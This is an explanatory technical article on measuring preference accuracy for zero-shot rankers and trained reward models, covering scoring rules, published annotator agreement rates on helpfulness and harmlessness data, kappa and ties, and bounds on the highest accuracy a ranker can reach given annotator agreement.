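# Annotator disagreement and the comparison of zero-shot with trained preference accuracy

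## How zero-shot and trained preference accuracy are measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing, then usually train it further on human judgements so that it works as an assistant. Preference accuracy is the share of cases in which a model, given two responses to the same prompt, picks the one that a human annotator picked. Researchers measure it for zero-shot rankers, which are language models with no training on human comparisons, and for trained preference models (often called reward models), which have had that training. The gap between the two figures bears on the disputed question of how much of a model's ability to predict people's preferences comes from pretraining alone.

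### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response an annotator preferred. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a silk shirt?" and a model gives two responses, "Blot it with a cloth, don't rub, then dab on cold water with a little white vinegar" and "I'd take it to a dry cleaner." An annotator reads both and picks the blotting answer, which makes it the chosen response and the dry-cleaner answer the rejected one. A ranker scores a point if it ranks the chosen response higher.

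Much of the evidence on this subject comes from the HH data (for "helpful" and "harmless"), a set of pairs that the AI company Anthropic collected in this way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so the preferred response in those pairs is the one the worker did not choose. The researchers largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' intuitions and did not expect much fact-checking; workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Roughly twenty workers supplied about 80 percent of the data.

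The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred one response. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, with no ties. Accuracy on the HH data therefore covers only pairs where the worker had a stronger preference, which probably makes the task somewhat easier than ranking arbitrary responses.

The HHH evaluation is a much smaller set. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote its comparisons themselves in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. There are about two hundred, with roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category for everything else. Each label records which response the researcher intended to be better, whereas labels in the HH data record which response a crowdworker chose.

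### Scoring without preference training

A pretrained model outputs probabilities, and a zero-shot ranker needs a rule that turns them into a choice. The simplest rule takes the response to which the model assigns the higher likelihood. For a prompt q and a response a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the log-likelihood is a sum:

log P(a|q) = Σₖ log P(aₖ | q, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

No term in the sum is above zero, so adding a token can never raise the total, and the rule tends to favor short responses. For example, if the blotting answer has 20 tokens and a total of −36, and the dry-cleaner answer has 8 tokens and a total of −12 (invented numbers), the dry-cleaner answer scores much higher, mostly because it is shorter.

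Dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage. Askell and colleagues did this when they compared responses under models trained only to imitate good examples, and reported a significant improvement where lengths differed. In the shirt example, the averages are −1.8 and −1.5, so the margin nearly disappears. The dry-cleaner answer still scores higher because stock phrases are easy to predict whatever their merit. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related problem in training, where a reward equal to the log-probability of each token biases a writing model towards triviality.

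For the HHH evaluation Askell and colleagues used a third rule, the empirical mutual information between prompt and response:

I(a,q) = log [P(a|q) / P(a)] = log P(a|q) − log P(a)

The model computes the log-likelihood of each response with and without the prompt, and the rule subtracts the second value from the first. This cancels out a phrase's general predictability, because a phrase that is likely anywhere gains little from the prompt. If the log-likelihood without the question is −54 for the blotting answer and −23 for the dry-cleaner answer, their scores are 18 and 11, so the blotting answer now wins. Askell and colleagues found the measure useful where responses differ greatly in length, and it made a significant difference to their results.

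The score does not measure quality, though. It is still a sum over tokens, so a long response that stays on the subject can score higher. Dividing by length puts the dry-cleaner answer ahead again, by about 1.4 to 0.9. The formula also doesn't separate good advice from bad, since "Rub it hard with hot water" is also far more likely after a question about stains than without one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Askell and colleagues found that the choice of metric barely altered the trends but greatly affected absolute performance. Zero-shot accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the scoring rule, and either may be the reason it is low.

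Likelihood is also indirectly related to judgement. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) applied the per-token rule to 799 pairs with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the harmful response scored higher in 24.8 percent of them. The paper notes that nobody asks the model to express this likelihood ratio. The model can generate text without making the comparison.

The alternative is to ask the model directly which response is better. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, gave the model the conversation, a principle such as a request for the less harmful response, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and a last line that stops where the answer should come. They then compared the log-probabilities of the two letters. If the blotting answer is (A), and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "(A)" and 0.3 to "(B)", the normalised probability of the blotting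 answer is 0.6/0.9, or 67 percent. They also put several worked examples before the question, so strictly speaking the method is few-shot. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a close variant in which the prompt contains the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and the model completes it with "True" or "False".

Questions of this form add a source of error, because a model may favour a letter or a position regardless of content. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of preference judgements in law, presents each pair to prompted models twice, with the order swapped, and averages the results. A model that answers "(A)" both times for the shirt pair earns half a point, the average score for guessing.

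The model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. For this, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used a model already trained on human helpfulness preferences, because it typically wrote better reasoning. The reasoning usually states the model's choice, so the probability of the answer letter that follows is close to 0 or 1 and is no longer a sensible measure of confidence. When the researchers used these probabilities as training labels, they limited them to between 40 and 60 percent, which does not change accuracy because each option stays on the same side of 50 percent. On 438 comparisons, reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of the larger 2022 models. The benefit does not extend to every kind of preference. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 prompted models on preferences about writing and found a correlation of only 0.08 between a model's reasoning capability and its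 accuracy.

Many recent papers use "zero-shot" for any model that works from a prompt, including commercial chat models whose developers have trained them on large numbers of human preferences. Wen and colleagues report pretrained and chat models as separate baselines. Only the pretrained models show what pretraining alone contributes. The Llama model in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* is instruction-tuned, so its result cannot show this.

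### Scoring after preference training

A trained preference model starts from the same pretrained network. For any prompt and response, the network computes a list of numbers, its hidden representation h. The preference model adds a second list of the same length, u, called a linear head. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products to get a single score, r. Training adjusts u, and usually the rest of the network too, so that chosen responses score above rejected ones.

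The loss, the quantity that training reduces, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It takes the probability that an annotator chooses one response over another to depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

With scores of 1.2 for the blotting answer and 0.2 for the dry-cleaner answer, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is also steeper (0.73 in size, against 0.27), so training adjusts the scores most on pairs where the model's order disagrees with the annotator's, even if the annotator made a mistake. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores for the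 same prompt, a score of 1.2 for an answer about a shirt can't be meaningfully compared with the score of a response to another prompt.

Researchers measure accuracy on preference pairs held back from training. Bai, Jones and colleagues, for example, held out 5 percent of their main dataset. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the commonly used definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A pair counts as 1 if the chosen response has the higher score, one half if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the mean over all held-out pairs. Zero-shot rankers can be measured the same way, so their accuracy can be compared with that of trained models. *LegalRewardBench* uses this metric for prompted models, models fine-tuned to write out a verdict and models that produce scalar scores. *Beyond Correctness* found a mean accuracy of 53.9 percent for its prompted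 models and 58.2 percent for reward models, where guessing gives 50 percent.

Part of such a gap may come from how the score is read from the model rather than from training. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same data, with the same loss. One kind had a linear head. The other had no head and computed its score from log-probabilities as β log [P(a|q)/P_ref(a|q)], where P_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The log-probability version depended more on the particular words of a response. It was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. Log-probabilities can therefore be the poorer readout even when training is identical, and comparing zero-shot likelihood with a trained linear head changes both the readout and the training.

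### Why the comparison matters

A preference concept is an internal representation of which response people judge to be better, and it must apply to new cases rather than just record particular pairs. "Internal representation" here means something that a simple readout could recover from the hidden numbers h. If pretraining already produces such a concept, preference training only has to select it from the many things the network computes and connect it to the output. Otherwise, preference training must create the concept from the labels.

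Labels can be few and fairly noisy if they only have to point to a concept the model already has, but if the model has to learn the concept from them, it also learns their gaps and mistakes. This difference becomes pressing when people cannot judge the responses reliably. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hoped that a weak supervisor would only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows", but their results were weakest on reward modelling. Wen and colleagues have since taken the same position with better results. They argue that pretrained models already have rich representations of helpfulness, so developers should not need to teach it.

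In some clear cases, training has to create a preference that the pretrained model lacks. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model could not have learned this private taste from pretraining, and their method, which works without outside labels, did no better than guessing. In other cases, pretraining shapes the preferences that a model has after preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. When scoring words for "the greatest thing ever", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". The log-probabilities of the pretrained models show a corresponding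 split between words about relationships and words about achievement. This is good evidence that reward models inherit leanings from pretraining, but because the two models inherited different leanings, it is hardly evidence that each inherited an accurate concept of what people prefer.

Neither accuracy figure is enough to determine whether training selects a concept the model already has or creates a new one. High accuracy after training is compatible with both, because the usual procedure changes the whole network. Training only a head on a frozen network would give better evidence. Low zero-shot accuracy may mean that the concept is missing, or that the elicitation (the prompt, scoring rule or small trained readout that turns a model's knowledge into a choice) was poor. Wen and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 3 models often did no better than chance with a carefully optimised prompt,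 but did far better on the same tasks after fine-tuning on labels they had generated themselves. A model may also represent which response people would judge better and still produce the worse one.

The zero-shot ranker and the trained preference model are both scored against labels from annotators who can disagree, so even a ranker with a perfect preference concept would score below 100 percent. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of the pairs that both had judged. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 1 for the shirt pair predicts that about 27 percent of choices will go to the dry cleaner, and a second annotator who once ruined silk with vinegar may well choose it. Bai, Jones and colleagues checked such predictions against held-out labels and found that models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, which suggests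 that the uncertainty comes at least partly from the annotators.

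## How often annotators agree on helpfulness and harmlessness

The agreement rate, written A, is the share of preference pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Published rates for language model responses range from 49 to 86 percent, partly because some pairs are harder to judge and partly because teams count agreement differently. Anthropic's figure of 63 percent for the HH data is easily mistaken for an agreement rate among crowdworkers.

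### The HH data and the 63 percent figure

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and limited the job to US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. The researchers judged the twenty or so most prolific workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. They put those who did well on a list of select workers for the rest of the project and banned a few others for very poor work.

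The researchers did not filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well, and spot-checking someone's writing was simpler than checking their labels. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be worth as much as a smaller set with more validation. Because the workers also relied on their own intuitions, the process did little to give them a common standard. A worker who likes short answers and one who likes thorough answers could choose opposite responses while both following the instructions.

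The researchers measured agreement only afterwards, by comparing their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs from the test set. The two groups agreed on about 63 percent of the pairs on average. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor compared with that in two OpenAI projects, the summarisation work (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) and InstructGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

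They also compared both groups with their preference models. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they were trained to predict. But the largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This may be because training on many workers' choices averages out their individual quirks.

The 63 percent figure is uncertain. With 320 pairs, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points in either direction. Bai and colleagues also suspected their sample was poor, because the preference models were several percent less accurate on it than on the full test set. If those pairs were unusually hard for people too, the figure is too low for the dataset as a whole. On the other hand, the dataset left out the pairs with the weakest preferences, and including them would probably have lowered agreement.

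The larger problem is that 63 percent compares two different groups. It doesn't show how often two crowdworkers agree, and that rate could be much higher or lower. Suppose all the crowdworkers share one standard and all the researchers share another, and the two standards conflict on 37 percent of pairs. The groups then agree on 63 percent of pairs, while any two crowdworkers agree on 100 percent. Now suppose that the researchers always agree with one another, and that each crowdworker independently matches them 63 percent of the time. Two crowdworkers choose the same response when both match the researchers or both differ from them:

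0.63² + 0.37² ≈ 0.53

The published figure is therefore compatible with any agreement rate among crowdworkers from 53 to 100 percent. The researchers and workers may well have applied different standards, since workers often overlooked broken web links, which the researchers considered one of the easiest kinds of lie to expose.

Bai and colleagues cite a mean human score of 75 percent on the HHH evaluation, from Google's work on its Pathways language model. This score measures how often people picked the answer that Anthropic's researchers intended, which again differs from how often people agreed with each other.

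### Published agreement rates

Other projects compared annotators from a single pool, as the definition of A requires. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used crowdworkers from a data-annotation firm. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, used undergraduate and graduate students. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students judged pairs from a Chinese-language dataset. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), graduate students relabeled part of the HH data.

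Two datasets cover less familiar kinds of response. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts chose between long research reports written by AI systems. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence in language models, and its three annotators stated preferences between responses in the same conversations.

| Source | Who was compared | Pairs | Ties | Agreement |
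|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, HH data | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 320 | None; weakest preferences dropped | About 63% |
| Bai and colleagues, HHH evaluation | Human raters with the researchers' intended answer | About 200 | One intended answer per pair | 75% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, HH data | Two graduate students per pair | 720 | "No preference" allowed | 59% strict, 81% lenient |
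| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with each other | 3 to 15 for each prompt | Every stored pair has a winner | Helpfulness 69.00%, safety 66.53%, combined 61.65% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Three students | Sample of 200 | Not allowed | Helpfulness 70%, harmlessness 86% |
| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students | 300 | Allowed, and counted as a third answer | 76.67% to 80.00% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per pair, from a pool of 16 | 5,651 | Two-way choice, judging by its kappa | 71.4% |
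| *AttuneBench* | Three annotators | Responses in shared conversations | Two-way choice | 49.1% to 62.6%, mean 57.6% |

Some widely used datasets have only one label per pair, so there is no way to calculate how often annotators agree. One example is the set of 16,038 pairs that *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) took from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The votes came from 6,120 people, so no single person's taste dominates the results.

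### Chance agreement and kappa

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all two-way choices, so an agreement rate of 63 percent is only 13 points above chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this:

κ = (A − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If the better response is equally likely to appear first or second, each annotator chooses the first about half the time. Pₑ is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the formula reduces to κ = 2A − 1.

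At 63 percent agreement, kappa is 0.26. Two annotators would get the same result if they always agreed on 26 percent of pairs and tossed coins for the other 74 percent. Agreement of 60 percent gives a kappa of 0.20, and 75 percent gives 0.50, so a 15-point increase in raw agreement more than doubles kappa.

The experts who compared research reports reached 71.4 percent agreement and a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of 0.428, the value given by 2A − 1. In *AttuneBench*, the pair of annotators with the lowest agreement, 49.1 percent, had a kappa of −0.02, which means they agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

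Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In a test in *ragR* (2026), two annotators judged whether a set of documents supported each of 30 statements. One marked all 30 as supported and the other marked 29, so they agreed on 96.7 percent. But someone who always answers "supported" would also match the second annotator 96.7 percent of the time, so Pₑ is 96.7 percent and kappa is 0. *SpecEval* (2025) also attributes low kappas to one label being much more common. Its annotators judged whether 60 model responses complied with the developers' rules, and most of the responses did.

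In preference pairs, unlike in these examples, shuffling the order of the responses keeps the two labels about equally common. If annotators must choose one of the two responses, kappa is then just raw agreement on a different scale. Kappa adds information when annotators can declare a tie, or when they judge responses one at a time as safe or unsafe.

Unanimity is another measure that needs care. All three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of the research-report pairs, which sounds much worse than 71.4 percent but describes the same votes. When three people choose between two options and split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agrees. If U is the share of unanimous cases, then:

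A = U + (1 − U)/3 = 0.578 + 0.422/3 ≈ 0.72

That is within a point of the published rate. A project that reports how often "all annotators agreed" will therefore seem to have noisier labels than one that reports pairwise agreement, even if the labels are equally good. Unanimous pairs can also serve as a consensus subset, and Zhou and colleagues built one to check their labels.

### Ties

How ties are counted can change the agreement rate by 20 points, even if the annotators' judgments stay the same. In an invented example, two people judge 100 pairs and may call any of them a tie. Both name a winner on 70 pairs, and they name the same one on 52 of those. Both call a tie on 8 pairs, and only one of them calls a tie on the remaining 22.

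- If only identical answers count as agreement, the rate is 52 + 8 = 60 percent.
- If the researchers drop every pair with a tie, it is 52/70, or 74 percent.
- If a tie counts as agreement with any answer, it is 52 + 8 + 22 = 82 percent.

If ties were not allowed and the annotators guessed whenever they wanted to call one, they would match on about half of those 30 pairs, and the agreement rate would be about 67 percent. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a similar spread in real data. On the same relabelled HH pairs, agreement was 59 percent on a strict count and 81 percent when "no preference" counted as agreeing with any label.

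Jin and colleagues' three rates correspond to 230, 236 and 240 matches out of 300, so they seem to have counted strictly, keeping ties in the total. That makes their result of nearly 80 percent more impressive, because people are less likely to match by chance with three options.

Preference accuracy normally covers only pairs with a winner. Frick and colleagues, for example, exclude ties when they calculate it. Accuracy should therefore be compared with an agreement rate that comes from forced choices or leaves out ties. The HH data fall somewhere in between, since the researchers dropped a pair if the original worker's preference was weak, but not if a second person would have found it close.

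### Similar and dissimilar responses

Annotators agree more often when the two responses differ more. Zhou and colleagues estimated how clear each pair was by having two large language models judge it ten times each and measuring how consistently they chose the same response. Human annotators agreed on 66 percent of the pairs where consistency was below 0.7, and on 79 percent where it was above 0.9. For the two groups of pairs in between, they agreed on 76 and 75 percent, so most of the difference is between the least clear pairs and the rest.

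The contrast between two responses affects annotator agreement more for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues compared their pairs with those in RewardBench, an earlier benchmark whose harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a harmful response. In their own pairs, both responses could be harmless, with one offering better guidance. Human annotators agreed with each set's preferred response on 89.1 percent of the RewardBench harmlessness pairs, but only 78.0 percent of the new ones. For helpfulness, the rates were nearly the same, at 74.8 and 75.4 percent.

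This may also help explain why agreement on harmlessness was 86 percent in *RMB* but agreement on safety was only 66.53 percent in *Safe RLHF*. *RMB* paired only responses that GPT-4 had scored differently. *Safe RLHF* took three to six responses to each prompt and paired each one with all the others, so some pairs contained two safe responses or two unsafe ones. Annotators have little basis for agreeing on which of two safe responses is safer.

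The HH data contain many close pairs. Bai and colleagues collected 86,000 of their comparisons with a single model, so the two responses in each of those pairs differ only because the model samples its words at random. Jin and colleagues instead generated responses with 65 models of very different sizes, grouped the responses to each prompt into five clusters and took one from each cluster. This produced large contrasts between responses, which is probably one reason their annotators agreed so often.

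Agreement may also fall as models improve and both responses in a pair become good. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were less accurate on pairs where both responses had high scores. They pointed out that two good responses tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### Training the annotators

Choosing and training annotators carefully seems to help less than one might expect. The firm that worked with Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90 percent of the time. The workers received written guides with examples, and the firm and the researchers discussed the workers' questions at regular meetings. The researchers also checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the labels. Even so, two workers agreed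 on only 69 percent of helpfulness comparisons.

That 90 percent is not comparable with A. A reviewer can approve any finished label that is defensible, and on a close pair either choice may be defensible. Two people who label the same pair independently must make the same choice to agree, which is harder.

For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues had language models list features that a good response might have. The student annotators picked the five most important before making a decision. Their agreement on helpfulness was 70 percent, almost the same as for the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*. The experts who compared research reports reached 71.4 percent.

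Agreement among those experts varied more with the subject. Kappa was 0.503 (roughly 75 percent agreement) for reports on law and regulation and 0.348 (roughly 67 percent) for reports on the arts. Individual annotators can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical annotator in one large dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

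### Separate and combined criteria

Asking one question at a time raises agreement. Dai and colleagues tested this directly, so the comparison is much cleaner than one between different projects. Their workers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and financial crime, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69.00 percent of the helpfulness judgements and 66.53 percent of the safety judgements.

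The researchers then asked workers for a single overall preference between responses from the first round of the project, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Agreement fell to 61.65 percent. With chance agreement at 50 percent, kappa fell from 0.38 for helpfulness to 0.23. The share of labels that the researchers approved in their checks also fell, from at least 90 percent to below 80 percent.

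Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is well organised and answers the request in full, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Most people could say which response does more of what the user asked and which is safer. But an annotator who has to give a single verdict must also weigh helpfulness against safety, and two annotators can do that differently even if they agree about everything else.

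The HH data resemble the version with separate questions, except that the helpfulness task also covered honesty. Workers therefore still had to weigh an answer's usefulness against any doubtful claims in it.

### Is "60 to 75 percent" a fair summary?

Jin and colleagues compare their result with an agreement range of 60 to 75 percent, while Zhou and colleagues write that agreement on preference labels is typically capped at 70 to 80 percent. The lower range fits the evidence better when two people from the same pool must choose between two ordinary responses. In these forced choices, agreement on helpfulness or overall quality ranges from 61.65 percent for a combined judgement to 71.4 percent for experts judging research reports. When helpfulness is the only criterion, agreement is about 70 percent among both crowdworkers and students, despite their different instructions.

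The range is too low for safety comparisons with an obvious contrast, where agreement can exceed 85 percent, and somewhat too high for personal matters such as emotional support, where mean agreement in *AttuneBench* was 57.6 percent. Applying the range to an agreement rate also requires knowing how the researchers handled ties. Small differences between projects mean little, because a sample of 200 or 300 pairs has a sampling error of about 5 or 6 points in either direction.

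The 63 percent figure for the HH data does not measure agreement among the crowdworkers who supplied the labels. Given the results from other pools, it is reasonable to assume that their agreement rate, A, is between 60 and 75 percent. Calculations about the dataset should use that whole range instead of treating 63 percent as known.

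## What an agreement rate implies about the highest possible accuracy

The accuracy ceiling, written C, is the highest accuracy any ranker could reach against the labels in use. It is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree, although many researchers treat that rate as the upper limit. If two people choose the same response on 63 percent of preference pairs, the ceiling can be anywhere from 63 to about 75.5 percent.

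Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), tried to trace the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They searched the literature and also asked a professional search service to do so. They quote six papers that state the belief outright, some by leading researchers in language processing, but none cites a source.

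Recent work on preferences still treats agreement between annotators as a limit on accuracy. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, describes this agreement as a "practical human reference ceiling". In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs. They compare their trained model's accuracy of 61.1 percent with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1 percent.

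### Why a ranker can beat the agreement rate

Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the wine stain, and 80 of them prefer the blotting answer. Two random people from this group both choose blotting with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose the dry cleaner with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68 percent of the time. A ranker that always picks the blotting answer matches a random person 80 percent of the time.

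The ranker matches a person's choice more often than another person would because it always predicts the majority preference. When two people are compared, either of them may hold the minority preference, so there are two chances for a mismatch instead of one.

Let q be the share of annotators who choose the more popular response, so that q is between 0.5 and 1. For a single pair:

agreement between two random annotators: a = q² + (1 − q)²

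accuracy of the best ranker: q

The best ranker picks the more popular response. Picking the other one would match a random annotator with probability 1 − q, and choosing at random between the two would give something in between. The ranker's advantage over the agreement rate is:

q − a = (1 − q)(2q − 1)

The highest possible accuracy is never lower than the agreement rate, and the two are equal only when the annotators are unanimous or evenly split. The gap is largest at a split of 75 to 25, where two annotators agree 62.5 percent of the time and the best ranker scores 75 percent.

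### The range for a whole dataset

In a real dataset, q varies from pair to pair. The agreement rate A is the average of a over all the pairs, and the ceiling C is the average of q. Knowing A is enough to confine C to a range:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The lower bound holds because a is a convex function of q, meaning that its graph curves upwards. A convex curve lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Since a equals q at both ends of the range (q = 0.5 and q = 1), the line between those ends is a = q. So a is at most q on every pair, and A is at most C.

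For the upper bound, let m = 2q − 1 be the margin of the vote, which is 0.6 for a split of 80 to 20. Substituting this into the formula for a gives 2a − 1 = m². Averaging over the dataset then gives:

2A − 1 = average of m²

2C − 1 = average of m

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Squaring is convex, so the average of m² is at least the square of the average of m:

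(2C − 1)² ≤ 2A − 1

Taking the square root and rearranging gives the upper bound. The gap between the two sides of this inequality is the variance of m, so the exact relationship is:

(2C − 1)² = 2A − 1 − Var(m)

For a given agreement rate, the accuracy ceiling is highest when annotators split by the same margin on every pair, and it falls as the margins become more uneven. At an agreement rate of 0.63, the highest ceiling is 75.5 percent, which requires a split of 75.5 to 24.5 on every pair. The ceiling is lowest when annotators are unanimous on 26 percent of pairs and evenly split on the other 74 percent. The best ranker then gets all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others right, so the ceiling is 63 percent, equal to the agreement rate, as is commonly believed.

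Real datasets fall between these extremes. If annotators split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and 60 to 40 on the other half, the agreement rate is 67 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent. With that agreement rate, the ceiling could be anywhere from 67 to 79 percent, depending on how the disagreement is distributed across pairs.

| Agreement rate (A) | Kappa | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Width of range |
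|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 60% | 72.4% | 12.4 points |
| 63% | 0.26 | 63% | 75.5% | 12.5 points |
| 70% | 0.40 | 70% | 81.6% | 11.6 points |
| 75% | 0.50 | 75% | 85.4% | 10.4 points |

Since kappa is 2A − 1 here, the highest possible ceiling can also be written (1 + √κ)/2. The range of possible ceilings is widest when A is 62.5 percent, so the ceiling is most uncertain for agreement rates in the low sixties, which are common for language model responses.

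The same inequality appears in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967), which analyses a rule that gives each new case the label of the most similar case already labelled. Let R* be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve. With two possible labels and an unlimited supply of examples, the nearest-neighbour rule has an error rate between R* and 2R*(1 − R*).

With unlimited examples, the nearest case is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second annotator's opinion of the same case. The rule's error rate is then the disagreement rate, 1 − A, and R* is 1 − C. Putting these into Cover and Hart's result gives exactly the bounds above. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, summarised the result in a simpler but looser form: the error rate is at most twice the minimum. At 63 percent agreement, this form only shows that the ceiling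 is no higher than 81.5 percent.

### Locating the ceiling within the range

Collecting a third label for each pair does not narrow the range. It adds only the rate at which three annotators are unanimous, U, which already follows from the agreement rate, A, through A = U + (1 − U)/3. At 63 percent agreement, three annotators are unanimous on 44.5 percent of pairs whether the ceiling is 63 or 75.5 percent.

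Researchers can tell the two cases apart by using larger panels. If ten people judged every pair, they would be unanimous on about 26 percent of pairs in the dataset with the lowest ceiling and about 6 percent in the dataset with the highest. Researchers could therefore learn a lot by collecting ten labels each for a few hundred pairs, even if the other pairs had only one label each.

Estimating q directly from a few votes overestimates the ceiling. With three votes, for example, a 3–0 vote counts as 100 percent and a 2–1 vote as 67 percent, so even a pair that splits annotators evenly is counted as at least 67 percent. At 63 percent agreement, this method gives a ceiling of 81.5 percent, which is above the highest possible value.

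Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a set of online comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 people each. With the labels grouped into seven categories, taking the observed votes at face value gave an estimate of 25.8 percent, and correcting for the small number of votes raised it to 39.1 percent. An existing classifier had an error rate of 38.8 percent, so it appeared to have much room to improve under the first estimate and none under the second. After allowing for noise in the labels and other uncertainties, Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

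A ranker's accuracy gives another lower bound on the ceiling. If a preference model matches 72 percent of held-out labels, the ceiling must be at least 72 percent, apart from sampling error, which is about plus or minus 3 points with 1,000 test pairs. The measured accuracy is also biased upwards if researchers try many models on the same test set and report the best one, because the top score is probably due in part to chance.

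A ranker's accuracy also limits how low the agreement rate can be. Rearranging the upper bound gives A ≥ C² + (1 − C)², so if a ranker is 72 percent accurate, annotators must agree on at least about 60 percent of pairs. If a team reports 72 percent accuracy and 55 percent agreement, the two numbers probably come from different groups of annotators or different pairs. Inoshita similarly treats a model that beats its estimated ceiling as a warning that the ceiling may be wrong, that test labels may have leaked into the training data, or that the model and the ceiling may have been measured in different ways.

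### Real systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored above the agreement rate. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in recordings of real trials. For these systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.836. A comparison group of systems that scored below their agreement rates had almost the same median agreement, 0.765, but a median score of 0.587.

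This disproves the claim that systems can never beat the agreement rate, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the papers were found by searching for cases in which they did. Most of the comparisons also set a system's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, against an agreement figure that may be a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this by noting that F1 and kappa are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as it can be when annotators mark phrases in a long text. Chance agreement on preference pairs is 50 percent, so comparing a model's accuracy with kappa would be misleading. A model that guessed would score 0.50 and appear to beat annotators with a kappa of 0.26.

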